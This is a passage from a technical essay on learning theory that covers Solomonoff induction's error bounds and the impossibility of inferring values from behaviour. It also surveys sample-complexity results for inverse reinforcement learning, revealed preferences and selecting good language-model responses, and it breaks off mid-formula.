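3. The weight starts at 1 or less, so this can happen at most *b* times.

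If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the method therefore fails to favour the right symbol at most 100 times, however long the sequence continues. This bound does not require the examples to be independent, and it holds even though the class of all computable sequences has infinite VC dimension.

The assumptions are in the weights and in the restriction to computable sequences. As with the codes for rules, a program's length depends on the language, and a grue hypothesis can be very short in some languages. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, *c*, so the bound changes from *b* to at most *b* + *c*. This makes little difference over a long enough sequence, but *c* can be larger than the number of observations anyone will ever make. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the initial weights to the non-logical axioms of a deductive system,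 which a reasoner has to supply before proving anything about a subject.

The bound also does not determine when the errors will occur. After a million correct predictions, the next one could still be wrong, and an observer who does not know *b* cannot tell how many errors remain. In addition, no computer can carry out the method exactly.

### What remains of Hume's problem

| Approach | What it assumes | What it promises |
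|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | independent cases from one distribution, and a class of finite VC dimension that contains a good rule | probably a low error, after a number of examples known in advance |
| Learning in the limit | one of a list of suitable hypotheses is true | the right answer eventually, with no deadline |
| Solomonoff induction | some program generates the sequence, and a choice of programming language | a limited number of errors, at unknown times |

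Each approach assumes something about unobserved cases, so none provides the assumption-free justification of induction that Hume argued was impossible. PAC learning makes the strongest assumption about how cases arise, and this makes it the only one of the three that the forager can use to decide when to stop collecting mushrooms.

PAC learning also settles a question that Hume's argument leaves open, which is whether some inductive methods are better than others even though any of them might fail. For anyone who accepts invariance and a class of rules, some are better, and learning theory lets us calculate by how much. It also lets us identify classes for which no method can give the guarantee.

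PAC learning doesn't settle whether invariance holds or where the class comes from. A forager moving from a wood to a meadow can at least look for signs of invariance by checking whether the soil and trees are similar. That question is easier than whether nature as a whole is uniform, but the forager still needs another induction to infer similar mushrooms from similar soil.

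## Why values cannot be read off behaviour alone

The forager could learn any mushroom's correct label by sending it to a laboratory, but there is no equivalent test for a person's values. An observer sees only what the person does, and very different values can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee every morning, and the guest always picks tea. The guest may like tea and choose accordingly, hate tea and choose against their own preference, or have no preference and pick tea from habit. A considerate host would serve tea in the first case and coffee in the second, and could serve either in the third.

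A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each state. A *policy* specifies what the person does in each state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, infers the reward function from the policy. This requires some account of how the person gets from wants to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the *planner* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

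| Reading of the guest | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | picks the drink with the higher reward |
| Hates tea and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | picks the drink with the lower reward |
| Acts from habit | 0 | 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards are |

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the chosen policy whatever the reward function.

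We can count the possibilities as we did for the mushroom table. Suppose the guest prefers tea, prefers coffee or is indifferent. A planner assigns one of two drinks to each preference, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and preference. Seeing the guest pick tea eliminates 12 pairs, but four planners remain for each preference, so the observation does not favour any preference over the others.

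To infer the guest's preference using probability, the host would have to know how likely a guest who prefers coffee is to pick tea. That depends on how likely each planner is, which the host cannot learn from the guest's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of another of Hume's arguments, that what ought to be does not follow from any description of what is.

Choosing at random between tea and coffee does not give a host a safe compromise. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to serve a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which has a regret of 2. If the host serves tea with probability *q*, the expected regret is 2(1 − *q*) for a guest who loves tea and hates coffee, and 2*q* for a guest with the opposite tastes. One of these is always at least 1, half the maximum. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 1, so even years of watching the guest have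 not given the host a better guarantee.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of this result. For the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, a policy's regret under that function and its regret under the same function with all signs reversed add up to the gap, so at least one of the two is half the maximal regret or more.

### The appeal to simplicity

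Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not help the host rule out the perverse guest, even if that hypothesis seems far-fetched. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

1. Any pair that fits the policy also generates it, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
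2. A short extra instruction also turns the policy into each of three *degenerate* pairs, which match the three readings of the guest. One combines a planner that just follows the policy with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The last reverses the signs in both parts of that pair.
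3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
4. A pair that agrees with human judgement about which actions are mistakes is considerably more complex.

If all four steps are right, a preference for simplicity leads the host to a degenerate pair. Steps 1 to 3 assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a description depends on the language.

If a planner turns a reward function into a policy, then a planner that first reverses the sign of every reward turns the reversed reward function into the same policy. The two reversals cancel, and describing them takes only a few extra bits. So whatever the guest wants, the hypothesis that the guest wants the exact opposite fits the guest's behaviour equally well and is about equally simple.

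Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the habit reading does no worse, because its planner never uses the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the habit reading in some states and the perfect-choice reading in others.

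### Is the true pair really more complex?

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and call their support for it "mostly qualitative". They point out that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that separates wants from mistakes has to specify the size of every such effect. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so choosing one pair seems to require information that the policy does not contain. Nobody has found a simple method for choosing, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

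One critic replied that this shows only that the intended pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy, which is also enormously complex. If the brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, that pair may be the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy.

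Suppose the shortest description of the policy is a million bits long and a degenerate pair takes 50 bits more. If the intended pair is that shortest description, then weights of 2⁻ᵇ for a description of b bits, like Solomonoff's, favour it over the degenerate pair by a factor of 2⁵⁰. If the intended pair takes 1,000 bits more than the policy, the same weights favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2⁹⁵⁰. Which pair they favour therefore depends on a tiny difference between two description lengths that nobody can calculate.

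The critic also argued that this reasoning would prove too much. Physicists look for laws and initial conditions that together generate all events, but a degenerate theory could start with an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that happens. If step 4 followed from the complexity of the intended pair, the same argument would show that simplicity cannot identify the laws of physics.

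This comparison exposes the gap in step 4, but it works less well for reversed signs. A physicist who adds two minus signs that cancel still makes the same predictions. But a host who infers a planner and a reward function then acts on the reward function alone, and so keeps only one of the two minus signs.

Armstrong later restated the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, so the rest has to come from another source. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express this as an inequality between entropies, which measure uncertainty. The inequality implies that the policy does not determine the pair of biases and preferences, but not that the right pair has a longer description than the policy. For example, a chess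 program's code determines both its moves and the score it gives each position. An opponent may be unable to work out the scores from the moves, but the code could still be the shortest description of the moves.

So step 4 remains unproved. But the host could rely on simplicity only if the shortest description of a human policy divided neatly into a planner and a reward function, where people would draw the line. Even the critic doubted this, and expected many components and a philosophical dispute about which of them count as wants. The sign-reversed pair would also still differ in description length by only a few bits.

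### Harmless ambiguities

Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the guest's preferences. A less obvious example is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*. Φ(*s*) can be any number chosen for state *s*, and γ is the *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Along any path, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the added terms cancel except for the starting state's number, which is the same for every policy.

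For example, suppose someone at home can walk to a café, drink tea worth 10, and go home again. Let Φ be 10,000 for the café and 0 for home, with γ = 0.90.

| | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | 0 | 9,000 |
| Drinking tea and going home | 10 | −9,990 |
| Value of the trip if γ = 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of the trip if γ = 0.91 | 9.1 | −90.9 |

At γ = 0.90, the two reward functions assign the same value to every plan. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

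Other ambiguities matter but can be resolved. If an observer knows that a person chooses optimally, watching them in enough different environments narrows the reward function down to harmless variants. The ambiguity between planners remains, because a perverse guest who hates tea makes the same choices in every environment as a sensible guest who likes it.

### Wrong models of rationality

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by assuming a planner. One common assumption is that the person always acts optimally. Another is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so that better actions are more likely and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A third, *maximal causal entropy*, treats the person as trading off reward against randomness in their actions. None of these models describes people accurately. Skalse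 and Abate worked out how inaccurate each model can be before the inferred reward function is also wrong.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none, and even a correct model does not reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the best action is still the most frequent and no action has zero probability | a wrong β |
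| Maximal causal entropy | no simple description known | a wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a guest picks tea on 73 per cent of mornings. The Boltzmann model implies that tea is worth 1 more than coffee if β = 1, and 0.5 more if β = 2, so the two estimates differ only in scale. Now suppose the guest prefers coffee but takes whichever drink is nearest, which is tea on 80 per cent of mornings. The model with β = 1 then implies that tea is worth about 1.39 more than coffee. Observing more mornings would make this estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

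None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions affect the environment. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that any such error, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error would do little damage.

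In the café example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.90 treats the plain and shaped rewards as interchangeable and may choose the shaped one. If the person's discount rate is really 0.91, staying at home is optimal under the shaped reward, although the person would enjoy the trip. The observer could exclude reward functions with such extreme numbers, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures. But this restriction is a further assumption about what the person wants, and the true reward function has to satisfy it.

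They also proved that a tiny error in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred preferences. However, their measure of error ignores the size of rewards, so a complete reversal can matter very little. A Boltzmann-rational guest with β = 1 picks tea 50.25 per cent of the time if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee, and 49.75 per cent if it is worth 0.01 less. An observer could easily confuse the two cases, but serving the wrong drink would reduce the guest's reward by only 0.01.

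Under more realistic models of people, behaviour can reveal even less about their values. People seem to discount hyperbolically, so an extra day's delay matters more to them tomorrow than a year from now. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such agents generally does not contain enough information to identify the right policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret approaches zero over time, the behaviour reveals the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions compare.

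### The comparison with induction

PAC learning gets around the no-free-lunch theorems partly by tolerating a small ε and δ. That tolerance cannot help an observer infer values from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the values remain undetermined even if the observer can predict every action in every state.

| | Learning labels | Learning values from behaviour |
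|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | labels of some instances | actions |
| What the learner infers | labels of other instances | rewards |
| What complete data would leave open | nothing | every reward function |
| What narrows the choice | a hypothesis class | normative assumptions |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs about planners or rewards that an observer has to add *normative assumptions*. One example is that the guest is Boltzmann-rational. Gorman and Armstrong suggest others, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, or that moral values matter more than tastes in food. They compare these assumptions to labelled examples in a task where most of the data have no labels. People constantly rely on such assumptions when they judge what others want, and often agree, which is why the perverse guest seems absurd. *Other versions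 of no free lunch in value learning* adds that programmers who fix an apparent bug in a value-learning system are often putting in their own preferences.

Like a hypothesis class, these assumptions exclude possibilities that the data allow. The forager can discover that a hypothesis class was a bad choice by testing a rule on fresh mushrooms, but it is much harder to discover that a normative assumption is wrong.

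### What more behaviour can reveal

Behaviour can refute some assumptions. If the guest sometimes picks tea and sometimes coffee in exactly the same circumstances, the guest does not always choose the one best drink. For a single choice, the Boltzmann model implies that adding cocoa to the menu leaves the odds of tea against coffee unchanged, which the host can check. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data simulated with the standard models.

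Such a test shows that a planner does not fit, but not which replacement is right. Suppose the guest takes whichever drink the host names first. This could be a bias towards the first option or a real wish to accept the first offer politely. Both explanations predict the same choices, but they imply different advice for the host. No test of behaviour can separate a pair from its sign-reversed version, because both predict the same action in every situation. Even the artificial "pungish" rule was easier to detect, since a single mushroom of the right kind could expose it.

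Asking the guest what they want does not solve the problem, because answering is also behaviour. A guest who chooses drinks contrary to their wants could also misreport those wants. The host has to assume that people describe their wants roughly honestly and accurately, which is sensible but cannot be established from the guest's answers.

Accurate prediction is a poor test of whether a system has learned someone's values. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day. Whether the user finishes a video depends on how well it matches five preferences and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. A system given all ten got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4. Choosing the video that users would prefer gave an average reward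 of about 3, although they finished only 46 per cent. In this model, preferences and irrationalities affect viewing in the same way, so swapping the names of the two groups would change the best recommendation without changing any viewing record.

Measuring how strongly someone pursues goals does not settle the question of habit either. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure by adapting the maximal causal entropy framework, so it assumes one of the models of rationality that the host would need to justify.

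Evidence other than behaviour may reveal values better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Examining the procedure in Alice's head could show which explanation is right, but only to someone who knows what each part represents. For a human brain, that would require a theory of which processes count as wanting something.

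Another option is to obtain the missing labels. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour with known rewards to infer rewards from new behaviour. They prove that with enough data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, even if people act badly or only gesture at what they want. This makes goal inference an ordinary supervised learning problem, so fresh labelled examples can reveal when the model is wrong.

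The method again relies on the invariance assumption that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. An experimenter can get labels by telling people to move a block to a target. Nobody can assign people their own deepest values, so the host would have to assume that people pursue those values as they pursue assigned tasks. An observer who instead adopts a model of rationality can prove how many demonstrations are enough, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) do in *Reward Compatibility*, but the same behaviour leads to different reward functions under different models.

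## Sample bounds for learning goals and preferences

The guest who picks tea every morning could have any reward function, so watching more mornings cannot guarantee that a learner finds the right one. A PAC guarantee is possible only for something the data could determine. To get such a guarantee for goals or preferences, researchers have changed what the learner has to find or what data it receives. Each change relies on an assumption that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

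| Data | What the learner has to find | Assumption that removes the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's actions | every reward function under which those actions are optimal | the expert acts optimally |
| A person's choices between options | what the person will choose next | a preference is whatever the choices reveal |
| Responses labelled good or bad | a good response to a new request | the labels are correct |

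### Estimating every reward function that fits

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) assumes that the observed expert always acts optimally. This excludes the guest who hates tea and chooses perversely, but infinitely many reward functions still fit the expert's behavior, so the learner estimates all of them instead of picking one.

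The setting has *S* states, *A* actions and *H* time steps, and a reward function gives each action in each state at each step a number between −1 and 1. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the expert could not do better by taking a different action in any state at any step. If a guest makes a single choice between tea and coffee and picks tea, the set contains every pair of rewards in which tea is worth at least as much as coffee. If we plot the two rewards against each other, the possible pairs fill a square, and the feasible pairs fill half of it.

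In problems with more than one step, a reward function belongs to the set exactly when it is the sum of a penalty, possibly zero, on each action the expert never takes and a form of potential shaping, which does not change which policy is best. The shaping part depends on where each action leads, so the learner has to estimate the probability of each next state as well as observe the expert.

To state a PAC requirement, Metelli and colleagues need a distance between sets of reward functions. They define the distance between two reward functions as the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. For two sets, they use the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other.

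If the host misremembers and thinks the guest picked coffee, the estimated set is the other half of the square. The true set contains the function that gives tea 1 and coffee −1, and its nearest neighbour in the estimated set gives both drinks 0. No other function has a larger gap, so the distance between the two sets is 1.

An algorithm meets the requirement if, in every environment and for every expert,

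Pr[distance(true set, estimated set) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The learner can query any state, action and step any number of times. Each query returns a random next state and the expert's action in the queried state.

### How many samples the set requires

Metelli and colleagues proved that for every algorithm that meets the requirement there is an environment in which the average number of samples is at least

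(*H*³*SA* / 1024ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + *S*/5).

This holds if δ ≤ 1/32, *S* ≥ 9, *A* ≥ 2 and *H* ≥ 12. The bound is therefore of order *H*³*SA*(ln(1/δ) + *S*)/ε².

For example, an expert moves around a 10-room house for 12 steps and has two possible actions in each room. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 1,728 × 10 × 2 / (1,024 × 0.01) = 3,375 and the second is 2.30 + 2 = 4.30, so the bound is about 14,500 samples. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

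| Change | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| none | 14,500 |
| δ = 0.01% instead of 1% | 22,300 |
| 20 rooms instead of 10 | 42,500 |
| ε = 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 58,100 |
| 24 steps instead of 12 | 116,200 |

As in ordinary PAC learning, requiring more confidence adds few samples to the bound. Adding steps raises it much more, because an error about where an action leads affects the rewards at all the later steps, which accounts for a factor of *H*². The third *H* appears because the environment may behave differently at each step, so the learner has to study the steps separately. If the environment behaves the same way throughout, the bound for the house falls to about 2,400.

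The two terms in the second factor come from two kinds of difficult environment. In the first, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, and the learner must identify that action. In the second, each action makes half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with *S*, and the number of samples the learner needs to tell them apart grows in proportion to *S*.

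A simple algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often and stops once its estimates are precise enough. As with the optimal bounds for VC classes, the remaining gap is wide in practice. For the house, the guaranteed upper limit for this algorithm is several billion samples.

### Narrowing the set

The feasible set is a safe target partly because it commits the observer to little. It always contains the reward function that assigns zero reward to everything, under which every policy is optimal. An observer who knew the set exactly would still have to choose a member of it, and Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to the usual ways of choosing one.

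Restricting the reward functions in advance, as a PAC learner restricts the hypothesis class, can make learning harder here. Suppose the guest can order from two kitchens. The first sends tea 50.1 per cent of the time and coffee otherwise, the second sends each drink half the time, and the guest orders from the first. If rewards depend only on the drink, the guest must like tea at least as much as coffee. A host who estimates the first kitchen's share of tea at 49.9 per cent concludes the opposite, and the estimated set of reward functions is at distance 1 from the true set. The distance stays the same however small the error, as long as the estimate falls on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

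The problem disappears if rewards can also depend on the order the guest places. If tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, then under the mistaken estimate a bonus of 0.002 for ordering from the first kitchen is enough to make the guest's choice optimal. Each reward function in one set is then close to one in the other. Metelli and colleagues give similar counterexamples for two other common restrictions, that rewards stay the same at every step and that the best action is better than the rest by a fixed margin.

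More evidence can also narrow the set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) add observations of less skilled people, such as amateur racing drivers alongside a professional. They assume the observer knows a limit on how much worse each of these people does than the professional, measured by the professional's reward function.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a second guest picks coffee, and the host knows that this choice loses at most 0.1 by the first guest's standards. Tea must then be worth between 0 and 0.1 more than coffee. The feasible pairs shrink from 50 per cent of the square to 9.5 per cent. A second guest who also picked tea would not have narrowed the set. The most informative people are therefore those who behave very differently from the expert but do almost as well. But the limit of 0.1 is an extra assumption,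 which the host could not learn by watching the two guests. Poiani and colleagues also found that estimating the smaller set takes more samples in the worst case.

### Actions that nobody has tried

Often the observer has only a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. Suppose that a guest always goes from the hall to the lounge, and that nobody in the records has ever opened the hall's other door, which may lead to a garden or also to the lounge. A candidate reward function gives 1 for reaching the garden and 0 for the lounge. This function is feasible if the other door leads to the lounge, but not if it leads to the garden, because the guest would then be acting suboptimally under it. No number of similar records would show where the door leads.

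Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that the feasible set is therefore not learnable from records that miss some combinations of state and action. They replace it with two learnable sets. The inner set contains the reward functions that are feasible wherever the untried actions lead. The outer set contains those feasible for at least one possible result of those actions. The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter pair of sets is learnable from the same records. One of their algorithms also ensures that, with high probability, the true set still lies between the two sets estimated from a finite sample.

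The inner set can be disappointingly small. If the records contain only the expert's own behaviour, every reward function in it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. Suppose the person who walks to a café for tea would find resting at home more pleasant than the walk. Any reward function that includes this fact falls outside the inner set, because the records don't rule out that someone who rests might end up at the café anyway, which would make resting the better choice. The observer can be certain only of reward functions that make each step of the walk at least as rewarding as every alternative, which comes close to copying the expert. Records of other people who tried more of the actions can remove this limitation.

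### Measuring how badly a reward function fits

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and the same two colleagues later proposed a less strict target. They measure a reward function's fit by the expert's regret under it, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the expert's policy.

Their example is someone who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available.

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Regret of choosing the muffin |
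|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The feasible set excludes both functions, although the first is almost right. Under the new measure, the user names a candidate reward function and a threshold, and the algorithm accepts the candidate if its estimated regret is below the threshold. PAC learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates are within ε of the true regret for all candidates at once. This resembles uniform convergence, with reward functions in place of rules.

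Part of the work is to estimate how well the expert does under each candidate. For a list of *N* candidates with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, enough demonstrations for this are

*m* ≥ (2*H*²/ε²) ln(4*N*/δ).

With 12 steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.6 (5 per cent of the largest possible total reward), the algorithm needs about 9,000 demonstrations for a list of 1,000 candidates and about 14,600 for a list of a million. This requirement depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, just as the finite-class bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. The algorithm also has to explore the environment to estimate how well the best policy would do.

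The new measure helps most when there are many states. Suppose the guest drinks something in each of a million equally common situations. The observer knows that tea is worth the same amount θ in all of them, between −1 and 1, and that the alternative is worth 0. If the guest chooses optimally and always picks tea, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the guest picks the alternative in just one situation and tea in the rest, θ must be 0, because the two drinks must be worth the same. To estimate the feasible set, the observer therefore has to check all million situations.

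If θ = 1, the guest loses only a millionth of the available reward through the single exception, so θ = 1 remains an excellent fit when measured by regret. PAC learning similarly tolerates rare mistakes. For environments in which *n* known features determine the rewards and transitions linearly, Lazzati and colleagues need on the order of *H*⁵*n*(*n* + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploration runs, up to logarithmic factors, and this bound does not include the number of states.

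Missing data remain a problem. In the unopened door example, the guest's regret under the candidate reward function is 1 if there is a garden and 0 if there is not, and the records cannot show which. The algorithm for fixed records therefore estimates the lowest and highest regret consistent with the data. For the door, these are 0 and 1, so the user at least learns that the records are not enough to determine the regret.

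The framework also covers experts who make mistakes, but the user must specify in advance a range that contains the expert's true regret.

### Predicting choices

In the theory of revealed preference, economists treat a preference as whatever a person's choices show. An observer who wants only to predict whether a guest will choose tea does not need to know whether the guest enjoys it, so the question of whether the choice reflects a want or a mistake does not arise.

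*Recovering utility* (2023) points out that learning a preference is an ordinary classification problem. An instance is a pair of options, and the label is the option the person chooses. A theory of choice is a hypothesis class, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the theory can accommodate every possible combination of choices. A theory with a low VC dimension is easier to learn and easier to refute.

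Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra introduced PAC guarantees to this field in 2006. Their learner sees the prices a consumer faced and what the consumer bought, and must predict purchases at new prices. They assumed that the consumer maximises some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good and satisfies a standard curvature condition. But the class of all such consumers has infinite complexity, so no finite sample is enough to learn it. Narrower classes are learnable, such as those in which purchases change at a limited rate as income changes.

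In 2020 Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique calculated VC dimensions for theories of choice under uncertainty. The options are bets whose payoffs depend on the state of the world, such as whether it rains.

| Theory | How the person values a bet | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | averages over the states, weighted by their probabilities | grows linearly with the number of states |
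| Choquet expected utility | averages with weights that need not add up like probabilities | grows exponentially |
| Max-min expected utility | considers many probability distributions and uses the worst | infinite for three or more states |

The second and third theories can describe people who dislike unknown odds, a preference that expected utility cannot explain. Learning these more flexible theories requires more data, and with three or more states, max-min preferences are not PAC learnable at all.

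*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) does similar calculations for plans that pay out over *T* periods. If a person gives each period its own weight, with no formula connecting the weights, the VC dimension is between *T* − 1 and *T* + 1, which is at least 364 for daily payments over a year. The VC dimension is smaller if the person discounts exponentially, because a payment after *t* days then has weight γᵗ and only γ is unknown.

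1. The difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in γ of degree at most 364. Unless the plans are identical, it is zero for at most 364 values of γ, and the person's choice can change only there.
2. For *n* pairs of plans, there are at most 364*n* such values. They divide the range of γ into at most 364*n* + 1 intervals. Counting the dividing points too, the person can make at most 728*n* + 1 different combinations of choices.
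3. To shatter the *n* pairs, the class needs 2ⁿ combinations. For *n* = 14 that is 16,384, but at most 10,193 are possible. The VC dimension is therefore at most 13.

At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 17,000 choices for dimension 13 and about 470,000 for dimension 366.

Preferences can also depend on context. Someone may prefer tea to coffee with cake but not with toast. A *conditional preference network* records, for each feature of an option, which value the person prefers given the values of the others. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) considers choices between options that differ in one feature. With *n* features that take *m* values each, the VC dimension is (*m* − 1)*n* if the preferences are independent, and *m*ⁿ − 1 if they can depend on one another in any way that doesn't form a cycle. For a breakfast with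 ten yes-or-no features, the VC dimensions are 10 and 1,023.

A guest who chooses what they dislike is as predictable as one who chooses what they like, so to infer what people want from the predictions, the host must also assume that people choose what they prefer.

### Selecting a good response

A third approach is to collect labels for what the learner is supposed to get right. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a common way of improving a language model's answers without changing the model. The model generates several candidate responses to each request, and a separate learned procedure selects one.

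The unknown reward function belongs to a known class and labels each response to a request 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. In training, the learner sees random requests, *k* responses to each from the fixed model, and the correct label of every response. It must then select a good response to a new request from *k* fresh candidates. PAC learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learner fails on at most a fraction ε of new requests.

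Selection is impossible if all the candidates are bad. Hanneke and colleagues therefore make a *coverage assumption*, that for essentially every request the model has at least some fixed chance γ of producing a good response. The chance that *k* independent candidates are all bad is then at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, and

*k* ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

candidates are enough to keep it below ε. If γ is 20 per cent, 24 candidates give at least a 99 per cent chance that one of them is good. If γ is 2 per cent, it takes 231. The assumption is demanding because it applies to each kind of request separately. A model that answers most questions well but can never answer some common type of question does not satisfy it.

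### The alignment dimension

In this task, the learner only has to avoid choosing a bad response when a good one is available. It does not have to label every response correctly, so VC dimension is the wrong measure of difficulty. Hanneke and colleagues define a measure that counts only the uncertainty that could lead the learner to make such a choice.

Given *d* pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same request, there are 2ᵈ ways to choose one winner from each pair. A class of reward functions *alignment-shatters* the pairs if, for each of these ways, it contains a function that labels every winner good and every loser bad. The *alignment dimension* of the class is the largest *d* for which it alignment-shatters some set of *d* pairs, or infinite if there is no largest.

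For example, suppose that there are infinitely many possible requests and that each has two possible responses, a cautious one and a bold one.

| What the learner knows about the reward function | VC dimension | Alignment dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious responses are always good, and bold ones may be good or bad | infinite | 0 |
| The same, except that the roles are reversed for one unknown request | infinite | 1 |
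| Each response may be good or bad, independently of the others | infinite | infinite |

In the first class, no reward function labels a bold response good and the cautious one bad, so the class cannot shatter even one pair. The learner needs no training data. It selects the cautious response if that is a candidate. Otherwise, all the candidates are the same bold response, which is good if any candidate is.

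In the second class, the bold response wins a pair only when that pair's request is the exception, so the class can shatter one pair. It cannot shatter two, because that would require a function under which the bold response wins for two different requests, and each function has only one exception. The dimension is therefore 1. In the third class, the pairs are independent, so the class shatters any number of them.

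The main theorem is that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. It resembles the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For rules with two labels, though, picking any best-fitting rule works whenever learning is possible, while here that method can fail even for the first class. A best-fitting reward function may classify every unseen bold response as good. A learner that relies on it then has no basis for preferring the cautious response and may choose the bold one every time.

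In another of their examples, no method can succeed if it labels responses good or bad before seeing the candidates. The responses to each request range from cautious to reckless, and all are good up to some point that differs between requests. The learner cannot know where that point is for a new request, so labels fixed beforehand will often be wrong when the candidates lie on both sides of it. But choosing the most cautious candidate always works if any candidate is good. Whether a numerical score learned in advance could succeed in general is an open question.

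The learner in the proof compares responses instead of scoring them.

1. From each training request, it takes two random responses and keeps the pair only if one is good and the other bad.
2. It uses these pairs to learn which of two responses is the good one. The VC dimension of this comparison task equals the alignment dimension.
3. For a new request, it compares every pair of candidates and selects the one that wins most often.

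To see why the last step works, suppose there are *G* good candidates and *B* bad ones, and every comparison between a good and a bad candidate is correct. Each good candidate then wins at least *B* comparisons. A bad candidate can beat only other bad ones, so it wins at most *B* − 1. Comparisons between two good or two bad candidates can go either way without affecting these bounds.

Up to logarithmic factors, a number of training requests of order

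*k*²(*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε

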